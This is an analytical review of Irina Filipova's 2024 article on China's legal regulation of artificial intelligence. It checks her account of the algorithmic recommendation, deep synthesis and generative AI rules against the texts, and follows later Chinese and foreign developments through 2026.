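# Irina Filipova's analysis of China's approach to regulating artificial intelligence

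## What is Filipova's article, and how does it tell the history of Chinese AI regulation?

*Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence: Experience of China* (2024) is an article by the Russian legal scholar Irina Filipova on how China makes law for artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared in Russian and English on 20 March 2024 in the *Journal of Digital Technologies and Law*, a journal from Kazan, Russia. Filipova traces how the Chinese state moved from plans and ethical codes to binding rules. She then weighs the strengths and weaknesses of the result and compares it with the approaches of the European Union, the United States, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. She mainly concludes that China was the first country to enact rules for the AI industry, which in her view confirms its claim to lead the world in AI. But each of those rules covers a narrow range of issues, and China had no general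 AI law when she wrote. She calls the approach sectoral, because separate rules deal with separate technologies or problems, and iterative, because officials issue a rule, see how it works, and revise it or add to it.

Filipova came to AI regulation from labour law. She is an associate professor in the department of labour and environmental law at Lobachevsky State University in Nizhny Novgorod (UNN), and she heads a research centre on AI regulation at Samarkand State University in Uzbekistan. In *Новые исследования правового регулирования искусственного интеллекта и цифровизации сферы труда*, a review of recent Russian and Belarusian books, Begishev and Tomashevski (2025) count her among the best-known legal scholars of AI and digital work in Russia and beyond. They describe her 2021 book on digital technology and labour as the first Russian monograph on that subject. She has also written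 a textbook on AI law, and UNN credited her with its online course in the field in a webinar notice, *Регулирование искусственного интеллекта* (2023).

Filipova's article on China came ten months after one on Europe. In the earlier article, Filipova (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expected European standards for AI to spread beyond the EU, but saw a flaw that the EU could not fix within its own approach. She argued that European law puts the human being at the centre, while the leading powers are trying to build AI superior to humans. In the article on China, she thought the EU's AI Act was unlikely to become a worldwide model.

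Filipova reads the texts of rules, compares them with those of other countries and puts them in chronological order, methods she calls formal-legal, comparative-legal and historical-legal analysis. She cites many of the Chinese texts in English translation, from the site China Law Translate and from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. A grant from the Vladimir Potanin Foundation paid for a trip to China to study AI regulation there, but she reports no interviews or enforcement data. She writes, for instance, that Chinese courts have heard many cases against companies that overused facial recognition, but doesn't say how many. Her account can therefore show what the rules require, but it offers little evidence of how regulators apply them.

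Filipova was also a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal. She discloses this at the end of the article and notes that the manuscript was reviewed on general terms. The journal received it on 10 January 2024 and approved it after review fifteen days later, so she describes China as it was at the start of that year.

### The levels of Chinese rule-making

Chinese policy usually starts with plans, in which the Communist Party and the State Council, the country's cabinet, set goals for officials and industry. Officials work towards these goals, but the plans do not legally bind companies.

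The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks binding rules. The party leads all law-making. The National People's Congress, which is the legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council's administrative regulations rank below laws. Ministries and similar bodies issue departmental rules, which need only a ministerial meeting and the signature of the department's head. Provinces and larger cities pass local regulations, which must not conflict with laws or State Council regulations. Filipova uses the word "bylaw" for a binding rule that a government body issues under a law.

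A departmental rule may add to the duties of citizens or companies only if a law or an act of the State Council provides grounds for it. General data laws can supply those grounds, so they can be important for AI even where they barely mention it. When a matter falls to several departments, they must either ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a rule together, which helps explain why so many Chinese AI rules carry the names of several agencies.

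The legislature of a province, or of a municipality of equal rank such as Shanghai, may regulate a matter on which the state has not yet legislated. Once national rules take effect, any local provisions that conflict with them lose their force. Shenzhen has more freedom because it is a special economic zone. With authorisation from the National People's Congress, its legislature may adapt national law, and the adapted version prevails inside the zone.

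The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that issues most Chinese rules on AI, fits awkwardly into this order. Filipova presents it simply as the main state regulator in the field, but DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes a single institution with both a party name and a state name, which belongs to the party's Central Committee and not to the State Council. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, told Kuo (*In a League of Its Own*, 2023) that the CAC houses the secretariat of a top-level cybersecurity commission that Xi Jinping chairs. The agency grew out of the party's propaganda system and began by policing online content. Laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information later widened its powers.

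The legal rank of the CAC's rules is uncertain. The CAC issues them as departmental rules, but the personal information law refers to "CAC provisions" where Chinese statutes normally refer to departmental rules, and DigiChina concluded that they might belong to some other category. The agency has also sometimes acted before it had a rule. In July 2021 it opened a security review of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after DiDi had raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange. Eight days later, it published a draft rule requiring such reviews before certain foreign listings. It fined DiDi $1.2 billion a year later and withheld the full decision, citing national security. Filipova says that Chinese agencies have wide discretion, but a history organized around legal texts and their dates will tend to understate it.

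### Plans, standards and ethics, 2017 to 2021

Filipova divides the history into two stages. From 2017 to 2021, Chinese institutions mainly produced plans, technical standards and ethical norms. The second stage began in 2021, when the state turned to legislation.

The central document of the first stage is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released in July 2017. Filipova calls it the first national initiative to treat AI as a goal in itself, where earlier programmes had treated it as a tool for other ends. The text, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has targets for three dates:

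| Target year | Technology | Size of core AI industry | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced level worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major theoretical breakthroughs, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | First system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms; ability to assess and control AI security |
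| 2030 | China as the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms |

Filipova matches her two stages to the plan's steps for technology and industry. She does not mention its separate timetable for law and ethics, which supports her better because the State Council intended to begin with norms and regulations in a few areas and build a system of AI law later, roughly the sequence she finds. The subjects of the early rules match the plan less closely. As she notes, the planners singled out self-driving vehicles and service robots for early rules, but the first national AI bylaws on her list concern online content and recommendations, so something other than the plan had changed which areas were regulated first.

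Filipova also misstates who runs the plan, saying that an AI Strategy Advisory Committee manages it. The Russian text of the article, *Правовое регулирование искусственного интеллекта* (Filipova, 2024), contains the same claim, so the translator did not introduce the error. Under the plan, the committee only studies long-term questions and gives advice. A leading group on science and technology reform coordinates the work, and an office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology carries it out.

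The Cybersecurity Law, in force from 1 June 2017, is the only law in this first stage. Filipova calls it the first stone in the foundation of later AI regulation. It concerned the protection of critical networks and China's "cyber sovereignty", and it mattered for AI largely because of the powers it gave the CAC. A white paper on AI standards followed in 2018, prepared for the first meeting of the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization. It described existing technical standards in China and abroad and proposed a system for developing international ones. Filipova writes that the aim was to draw future international standards closer to Chinese ones. In her view, this technical work also prepared the ground for ethical norms.

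Those norms began with the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019. Filipova traces the principles to 2018, when the government commissioned the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence to work on them. However, according to *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter and BAAI led the release. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) also credits Peking and Tsinghua universities and an industry league whose members include Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The signatories committed to privacy, dignity, freedom and international cooperation. Under the heading of long-term planning, they also called for continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that equals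 or exceeds human ability in all areas.

Filipova then skips to September 2021, omitting a Chinese expert group's governance principles for "responsible AI", which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) presented in English in June 2019. The omission makes official work on AI ethics look slower than it was. If the 2019 principles are counted, China had its first ethical norms before the plan's 2020 deadline.

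The 2021 document is the code of ethics for new-generation AI, which the Ministry of Science and Technology published. Filipova reports that the code allows people to decline a service that uses AI, or to stop dealing with an AI system at any point. According to a note in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, the code came from a state AI governance committee and contains no means of enforcement and no penalties.

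Later events give some support to Filipova's view that ethical norms in China prepare the way for legal ones. The norms were a list of values in 2021 and have since gained a review procedure. Geopolitechs reported in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) that ten government agencies jointly issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI research and technology in April 2026. These measures built on trial measures from 2023, which make institutions primarily responsible for reviewing their own work.

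### Laws and bylaws from 2021

Filipova opens the second stage with two laws and a State Council regulation from the summer of 2021. Bylaws specific to AI and two local regulations follow. The main instruments, with the dates she gives, are these:

| Instrument | Level | Issued | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law | Law | 10 June 2021 | 1 September 2021 |
| Critical information infrastructure regulations | State Council regulation | 17 August 2021 | 1 September 2021 |
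| Personal Information Protection Law | Law | 20 August 2021 | 1 November 2021 |
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions | Bylaw | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Shenzhen AI industry regulations | Special economic zone regulation | 30 August 2022 | 1 November 2022 |
| Shanghai AI industry regulation | Local regulation | 22 September 2022 | 1 October 2022 |
| Deep synthesis provisions | Bylaw | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
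| Interim measures on generative AI | Bylaw | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

The first of the three bylaws covers algorithms that select or rank what users of an online service see. The second covers technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video, which Chinese law calls deep synthesis. The third covers services offered to the public that use generative AI, meaning models that produce content. Filipova uses the personal information law to show how the legislature and regulators divide the work. In this framework law, the legislature set out principles, powers and responsibilities and left the detail to regulators, above all the CAC.

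The "legislation" of the second stage includes two laws, neither of which is about AI as such. Every national rule on the list that is about AI ranks at the lowest national level, where an agency can issue it without a vote in the legislature. This helps explain the speed Filipova admires. It also explains why she gives so much attention to the idea of a general AI law, an unofficial draft of which scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had published in August 2023.

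Filipova includes Shanghai and Shenzhen because cities with many millions of people and large technology industries can be important regulators themselves. Both cities wrote their AI regulations mainly to promote the industry. Shanghai's legislators wanted to mobilise supercomputers and data centres and bring AI into city government, while Shenzhen's combined promotion with ethical safeguards against discrimination and breaches of privacy.

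The two stages overlap. Filipova puts the ethics code of September 2021 at the end of the first stage, but it came out after the Data Security Law had taken effect. Her stages describe which type of document dominated better than they mark two separate periods.

Filipova's stages also show movement in only one direction. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, describe cycles over the same years: little regulation and heavy investment from 2017 to early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, and then looser restrictions to promote growth until early 2025, when the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek opened a new era. Filipova's second stage covers both the crackdown and the relaxation. Her scheme accounts well for the growing number of rules, but that number does not show how hard the state was pressing companies at a given moment. The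 Carnegie version is more useful for judging that.

### Three races

In her introduction, Filipova separates three contests that people often treat as one: the level of AI development, its pace, and the development of AI law. Her 2023 article on Europe cites a similar, earlier idea from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who wrote in 2021 of a shift from a "race to AI" to a "race to AI regulation". Filipova treats pace as a separate contest, which lets her describe China as behind in one respect and ahead in another.

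At the start of 2024, Filipova ranked China second in AI, behind the United States and well ahead of everyone else, citing the Global AI Index, an international ranking. She thought China was strong in data, infrastructure and commercial use, but short of advanced chips and skilled personnel. Her ranking is now dated. In July 2025, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment judged that China's AI had become a genuine competitor at the global frontier.

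Filipova ranked China first on pace. This is the least supported of the three rankings, and she gives no measure or source for it. She does cite the volume of data available to China's developers as a reason to expect the country to catch up by 2030, its target date.

Filipova saw China and the EU as competing for the lead in AI regulation, with the United States behind both. Her case for China rests mostly on who legislated first, and the evidence supports her on generative AI. The timeline in *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the German China-studies institute MERICS, lists China as the first country with final rules on the technology, in July 2023. The broader claim that China was the first to regulate the AI industry at all depends on what counts as regulating it. Filipova herself mentions a 2008 South Korean law on the development and distribution of intelligent robots.

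## What do the Chinese rules require, and does Filipova report them accurately?

Filipova reports most of the duties in the three bylaws correctly, but she makes several mistakes about their purpose and reach. She presents the rules on algorithmic recommendation as a measure against monopolies and reports a ban that regulators had deleted from the draft. She also says the generative AI measures provide for an appeal to the courts, though they never mention courts. Finally, she describes a system of assessment and filing as licensing.

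### Algorithmic recommendation

The provisions on algorithmic recommendation cover anyone who uses algorithms to provide information online in mainland China. Article 2 lists algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. The same rules therefore apply to a short-video app, a search engine and a food-delivery platform.

Filipova writes that the rules aim to prevent monopolistic behaviour by AI platforms and so protect users. The opening article, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, lists other aims: promoting socialist core values, safeguarding national security and the public interest, protecting lawful rights, and helping internet services develop healthily. Only Article 15 deals with competition. It bars providers from using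 algorithms to restrict rival services unreasonably or to engage in monopolistic conduct. The provisions set no fine for breaking Article 15, and Article 32 leaves the matter to other laws. A company that fails to file its algorithm, however, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

The mistake probably comes from a list of changes between the draft and the final text, which Webster placed above the translation. Filipova's summary follows four of his five points, often in nearly the same words. Three of them, the clause on competition, the ban on algorithmic fake news and the protection of older users, are additions to the draft. The fourth is a deletion, which Filipova reports as law. The draft would have barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final Article 10 bars only tags based on unlawful or harmful keywords. Filipova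 cites a different translation, from China Law Translate, but the resemblance suggests that she used Webster's list and misread one item.

Filipova is more reliable on the rules for users and workers. Providers must explain the basic principles of their algorithms (Article 16), let users delete the tags attached to them, and give an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on someone's interests (Article 17). Platforms that assign work must protect workers' pay and rest (Article 20). She slightly overstates the rules when she says consumers have a right to switch recommendations off. Under Article 17, a provider can offer either an off switch or an option that ignores the user's personal characteristics. A video platform could keep recommending popular videos to someone who has opted out of personalisation.

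Her summary of these provisions omits algorithm filing, although the later bylaws build on it. Providers must file if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that they can shape what the public thinks or move people to act together. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and other details (Article 24). If the papers are complete, the CAC or its local counterpart has thirty working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. Article 27 also requires a security assessment.

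Filipova also understates how far the provisions control content. She mentions that providers must limit negative information, but they must also promote approved information. Article 11 requires them to show content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, in popular-search lists and in pop-up windows. News services need a permit and may carry news only from state-approved sources (Article 13).

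### Deep synthesis

According to Filipova, the output of deep synthesis services must comply with information controls and carry a label, and providers must prevent misuse and register their algorithms. She adds that nobody may publish AI-made content without special labelling.

The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, support Filipova's account of the rules on content and misuse. Providers must verify users' real identities (Article 9) and review what users enter and what the system produces (Article 10). If a tool can edit faces or voices, its provider must prompt users to obtain consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit (Article 14). The provider must also assess the tool's security (Article 15).

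The provisions' labelling rules are more selective than Filipova suggests. Article 16 requires providers to mark everything their users make or edit, but the mark must not interfere with use and need not be visible to viewers. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label only where the content might confuse or mislead the public. It lists chatbots and writing tools that simulate people, imitated voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic immersive scenes, and other functions that generate or significantly alter content. In remaining cases, the provider need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

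Filipova also ties the duty to label to publication, while Articles 16 and 17 place it on the provider of the tool. Article 18 requires everyone else only to leave the labels intact. The closest match to the ban she describes on unlabelled publication is Article 9 of the earlier recommendation provisions, which requires a platform that finds unmarked synthetic content to mark it before letting it spread further.

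Article 19 requires filing only from providers whose services can influence opinion or mobilise people, a narrower group than Filipova implies. However, the duty also extends further than she implies, to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the underlying technology. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) concluded that both the company behind an application and the supplier of its model or algorithm must file. It also noted that the CAC's online system puts deep synthesis in the same category as the generative algorithms in the recommendation provisions, which settled a dispute over whether the two were different.

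### Generative AI

AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contains the full English text of the third bylaw. Providers must uphold socialist core values and take steps against discrimination when they choose training data and design algorithms (Article 4). If they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter (Article 14).

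Filipova correctly reports that providers must work to make their training data more accurate. Article 7 also requires lawful sources, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal ground for using personal information. These duties are general, and a later national standard gives more detail. In a note to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Georgetown's CSET explains that the final standard describes procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET was unsure how far anyone could enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

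According to Filipova, the measures call on administrative authorities and courts at all levels to be cautious and tolerant towards AI. She is right about the authorities, but neither Article 3 nor Article 16 gives courts a role. Article 3 commits the state to "tolerant and cautious" management of generative AI services, with different treatment for different categories, and Article 16 assigns supervision to government departments.

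The mistake matters because Filipova uses the supposed appeal to explain a court decision. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright can protect AI-generated content, though it had previously denied such protection. She presents the ruling as a response to the measures and notes that it conflicts with the US position. But the measures do not address copyright in AI output. They only require providers to respect existing intellectual property. The judges may have shared the government's wish to encourage AI, but Filipova's link between the measures and the ruling is conjecture, because she cites a newspaper report and no passage in which the court relied on the measures.

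### "Licensing" and a mistranslation

Filipova lists several measures that China had and other countries lacked at the end of 2023. The first is licensing, which she describes as supervision of advanced models that could threaten public safety. None of the three bylaws creates such a licence. Article 17 of the generative AI measures requires a provider to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. This requirement depends on the service's possible social effect, not on how advanced the model is. Article 23 mentions permits, but only those that other laws and regulations require.

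The filing requirement can still keep a service off the market. Officials do not issue a number if the papers are incomplete, and Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions requires app stores to check an app's assessment and filing. A store that finds a violation must respond, for instance by refusing or removing the app. Filipova could have argued that the system works like licensing in practice, but she doesn't, and the texts alone do not show that it does. A licensing authority decides whether a company may start offering a service, whereas Article 24 of the recommendation provisions lets a company file after it has started.

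The second item on her list is mistranslated. The English version lists a "refusal to license" companies that research, develop and use generative AI but do not serve the public, which reads as if China forbade private development. The Russian original says "отказ от лицензирования". "Отказ" can mean a refusal, but with "от" it means giving something up, so Filipova meant that China does not require these companies to be licensed.

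Article 2 of the measures supports the Russian version. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Chinese text has the same exemption. The Russian wording is slightly inexact, though, because these bodies are exempt from all of the measures, not just from needing a licence. They must still obey other laws, including those on data and personal information.

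### One company under three bylaws

Suppose a company opens a chatbot to the mainland public and the chatbot also recommends videos. The recommendation provisions have applied to such a video feed since March 2022. The chatbot itself would have come under the deep synthesis provisions in January 2023, because Article 23 includes question-and-answer dialogue, and under the generative AI measures that August. If the company launched after that date and its service could influence public opinion, its main duties under the three bylaws would be these:

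| Stage | What the company must do | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Private development | Nothing under the generative AI measures while the public has no access | Generative AI 2 |
| Preparing the launch | Make sure that training data meet the rules; carry out a security assessment | Generative AI 7, 17; deep synthesis 20; recommendation 27 |
| First ten working days of service | File the algorithms | Recommendation 24; deep synthesis 19; generative AI 17 |
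| Running the chatbot | Verify users' identities, review inputs and outputs, label the output, protect users' records | Deep synthesis 9, 10, 16, 17; generative AI 11, 12 |
| Running the video feed | Explain the recommendations, offer an opt-out, promote approved content | Recommendation 11, 16, 17 |
| Changing or closing the service | Update the filing within ten working days of a change; cancel it within twenty of closing | Recommendation 24 |

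The overlap is less burdensome than the number of articles suggests, because the later bylaws refer back to the earlier ones. The generative AI measures require providers to follow the deep synthesis provisions for labels and the recommendation provisions for filing. The exemption for private development is also narrower than it seems, because Article 7 of the generative AI measures covers training done before a launch. A company that plans to serve the public therefore has to choose its data with the measures in mind from the start.

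### Does the 2023 revision show iteration?

The generative AI measures are a good test of Filipova's claim that Chinese rule-making is iterative, though she doesn't use them as one. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, and seven agencies issued a noticeably less strict version three months later.

The biggest change was in who had to comply. The draft covered anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public. PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) explains that the July text dropped the reference to development and added the exemption for organisations that do not serve the public. PwC also thought the rules no longer covered companies that serve the public only indirectly. That reading is doubtful, because Article 22 still counts a company as a provider if it offers its service through a programming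 interface.

Penalties also became milder. According to PwC's Chinese commentary, the drafters removed fines and the power to end a service. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators now begin with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. PwC credited the changes to public feedback on the draft. Other amendments did not favour industry. A comparison by the law firm Zhong Lun shows that the July text added national security and the public interest to the aims in Article 1.

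This history supports only part of Filipova's claim. The regulators quickly revised the measures in response to objections, but before the measures took effect. They had no practical results to learn from, so the episode is an example of consultation, not of iteration as she defines it.

### Rules that came later

The rules on facial recognition fit her definition better. Filipova describes a draft that the CAC published in August 2023, which she expected to be adopted in 2024. The draft barred the use of facial recognition to analyse race, ethnicity, religious belief or health, unless the person consented or national security required it. Building managers would have to offer another way of checking identity to anyone who wanted one. In her reading, the draft restricted banks, airports, hotels and other non-state users, while the police and security agencies could keep using the technology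 widely.

The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the final measures in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 June. The measures keep the principle of choice, so an organisation may not make facial recognition the only means of verification if another method would serve the same purpose. Courts had already been applying the Supreme People's Court's rules on civil disputes over facial recognition since August 2021. Filipova says that court cases helped the drafters, which would make this an instance of practice shaping a new rule.

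On 7 March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies issued new labelling measures, titled in English *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures are based on the earlier bylaws and develop the distinction in the deep synthesis provisions between visible labels and marks embedded in a file. This is close to the gradual refinement that Filipova describes, but the new measures supplement the old provisions rather than replace them. Han Kun's April 2026 overview still presents the recommendation and deep synthesis provisions as part of the current system.

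The newest bylaw concerns AI companions, which simulate a personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* lists a draft on 27 December 2025, adoption on 10 April 2026 and entry into force on 15 July 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI rules, from content control to wider social risks. Its researchers warned that the burden on companies would depend on whether the rules covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots.

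The final text largely settled that question. The December draft covered any service that simulated human traits and interacted emotionally with people, while the adopted version covers only "sustained emotional interaction". Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that it excludes customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research. The agencies narrowed the draft after consultation, as the CAC and its partners did with another draft in 2023.

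Companion services must remind users to take stock after two hours of continuous use, show pop-up warnings when someone appears dependent, and intervene when someone is in extreme distress. Sixth Tone reports a further restriction in the headline of a 2026 article, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Xinhua links the concern about young people to a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI and not real people.

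According to Xinhua's Chinese report, the rules also provide for security assessments and algorithm filing, which regulators introduced for recommendation algorithms in 2022. The rules would apply to the company with the video-recommending chatbot if it gave the chatbot a human-like personality and offered it to the public as a lasting companion, but not if the chatbot only answered questions and suggested videos.

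## How does Filipova judge the state-led approach, and have her forecasts held?

Filipova judges the Chinese approach mostly favourably. She admires its speed and flexibility but finds repetitive rules, competing agencies and weak privacy protection. Her main forecast, a cautious one, was that China would move towards a single general AI law. By early December 2026 China still had no such law, though its government kept promising one. She was largely right to doubt that the EU's AI Act would become a worldwide model, but her forecast about the United States was largely wrong.

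### Five features and Petit's two groups

Filipova names five features that distinguish the Chinese approach. The first two are that it is iterative and sectoral. The third is quick response: regulators meet a new technology with a document of general principles, so that developers, investors and users know what to expect. The fourth is ideological control, which includes the censorship of algorithms. The fifth is that government agencies have broad powers to issue bylaws, which they use to make many exceptions to the laws. Her source for the fifth is a Russian review of one statute, the Personal Information Protection Law.

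Filipova compares China with other countries using a distinction from Nicolas Petit, a legal scholar who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. In her summary, a "legal" approach deals systematically with the questions AI raises, while a "technological" approach follows the technology and handles problems one by one. She puts China in the technological group because it regulates AI through separate bylaws.

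The label fits those bylaws better than it fits Chinese law as a whole, because the Personal Information Protection Law, which Filipova counts among the main acts related to AI, applies across industries and technologies. Petit's distinction also separates countries only roughly, because Filipova sees a technological approach forming in the United States too, although she finds American rules far less developed than Chinese ones.

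### Advantages and drawbacks

Filipova credits China with being the first country to regulate several AI issues and with flexibility, which she attributes to pragmatic officials. She also praises China's willingness to learn from others. For example, the drafters of its personal information law studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and took some ideas from it. She cites the Model Law, an unofficial draft of a general AI law, as an example of flexibility, but this is weak evidence because scholars wrote it and the state had adopted none of it.

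She adds that state surveillance gives Chinese developers large datasets for training AI. A few paragraphs later, she counts widespread facial recognition as a threat to privacy. She doesn't ask whether China could keep the data advantage if it protected privacy better.

The other drawbacks follow from the sectoral method. Different bylaws repeat the same duties, and several agencies with poorly defined powers claim a role in regulating AI alongside the CAC. DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the Model Law from August 2023, supports her point about the agencies. One contributor, Mingli Shi, described the problem with a Chinese expression, "nine dragons governing the water". She wrote that the personal information law had made the CAC the coordinator for privacy, but supervision remained divided among the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others.

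Filipova is less critical of ideology. She reports that some foreign researchers consider it a significant drawback, but replies that ideology influences regulation elsewhere too. She also cites research showing that Chinese social media users express anxiety about AI despite state control, and infers that public debate can correct ethical norms. She gives no example of a rule that changed because of this anxiety.

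### Flexible about business, strict about content

Filipova concludes that flexibility lets China promote AI instead of putting up barriers for developers, but she concedes that some barriers exist and that they concern socialist values. These claims are compatible if the flexibility extends to costs and penalties but not to political content. When regulators revised the generative AI measures in 2023, they dropped fines and exempted private development but kept the duty to uphold socialist core values.

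Angela Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, offers an explanation for this split in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that the Chinese government regulates AI so actively mainly because it fears losing control over public discourse. In April 2018, for instance, Chinese app stores temporarily removed the news app Toutiao for circulating inappropriate content. The authorities then made its owner, ByteDance, add automated and human checks to align the content with socialist values.

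Elsewhere, Zhang argues, the state has little reason to be strict, because it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American limits on chip exports and an economic slump from early 2023 made the state even less willing to burden them. The slump can't be the whole explanation, because regulation was also light between 2017 and early 2020, when the economy was growing steadily at around 6.5 percent a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

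Zhang also thinks that the generative AI measures and the local AI laws do little to protect the Chinese public. In her view, they serve mainly to signal to the industry that the state wants growth and to help companies and agencies coordinate. She expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American competitors, at the risk of accidents that stricter rules might have prevented. Filipova considers the leniency a strength and says little about that risk.

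A comment by the lawyer Hunter Dorwart in the DigiChina forum gives Zhang's view some support. He wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had enforced the personal information law's provisions on automated decisions. But her judgement is less true of later rules. The 2025 measures on facial recognition and the 2026 rules on AI companions both give individuals specific protections.

Like Filipova, Zhang calls the security assessment of generative AI services a licensing requirement because it comes before launch, though this classification is disputed.

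### Facial recognition and social ranking

Filipova's most serious charge is that facial recognition feeds a ranking of citizens. She writes that the system automatically detects offences and gives people points for each one, and that people with more points rank lower and have worse access to jobs, services and travel. Her source is a 2018 study of the social credit system by Fan Liang and colleagues. That system is a group of state programmes that record whether people and companies obey the law and meet their obligations. The government's plan for building it ran until 2020, so the study could not describe the result.

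Later research does not support her view. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2021), Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee of MERICS described a fragmented system that dealt mainly with companies' compliance with regulations. They found no single national score for citizens. The best-known penalty for individuals, a ban on buying plane and high-speed rail tickets, typically falls on people who have defied a court judgment, such as an order to pay a debt, and does not depend on cameras.

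Some cities did experiment with points. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started each resident with 1,000 points and deducted some for misconduct. A high total there was good, the reverse of what Filipova describes.

She also writes that Chinese law accepts social ranking through facial recognition, but Article 26 of the personal information law counts against this. Organisations that install cameras in public places may use the images only for public security, unless the person filmed separately consents. "Public security" is broad enough to leave the police ample room to watch people, so Filipova's general criticism of surveillance is still valid, but her description of an automated points system is not.

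### China compared with other countries

Filipova calls the European approach comprehensive, rigid and risk-based. The AI Act covers nearly all kinds of AI in one law and regulates each use according to its risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on others, such as AI in health care and law enforcement. She argues that the EU is rigid because it prioritises fundamental rights, and that this partly hinders innovation. In her account, European policymakers initially focused on limiting AI's harms while Chinese policymakers focused on realising its potential, but this difference was fading by 2024.

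The EU has turned out to be less rigid than Filipova thought. She had expected its AI Act to apply from 2026, with a few provisions starting earlier, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Filipova's forecast that the EU AI Act would not become a worldwide model like the GDPR has largely held. South Korea and Vietnam have passed AI laws with duties that depend on risk, so the European idea has spread, but neither country copied the whole Act. Her explanation is less convincing. She thought the EU would have less influence partly because China had overtaken it in making rules, but the GDPR became a model without being the first data protection law. The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules is a more direct obstacle, because other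 governments cannot yet see how those rules work in practice.

She describes American AI law as a patchwork, at least one or two years behind China and the EU. Its main parts at the start of 2024 were two federal laws and three presidential orders. She saw the latest order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, as a promising step towards comprehensive regulation. It required developers of powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. She also expected new Chinese and European rules to encourage American legislation.

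President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress passed no general AI law in 2024 or 2025. Filipova's narrower prediction that new federal laws would deal with specific issues was more accurate. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, for example, prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

When Filipova wrote, Japan and Singapore preferred guidance to binding rules, and she thought this put them closer to the United States than to the EU. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it mainly promotes research and use and contains no penalties. South Korea was already working on a general AI law, which Filipova considered risk-based like the EU's but friendlier to innovation. Its parliament passed a later version in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026, while China was still discussing a general law of its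 own. South Korea's law places extra duties on "high-impact" AI and, unlike the EU's Act, bans no uses.

### The Model Law

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the Model Law in August 2023, a few months after the State Council put an AI law on its work plan. The Model Law would cover the research, development, provision and use of AI in China, and activities abroad that affect China's national security, public interests or citizens. According to Filipova, its principles include benefit to people, safety, transparency, accountability, fairness, environmental protection, innovation and international cooperation. Article 14 adds a duty to uphold socialist core values.

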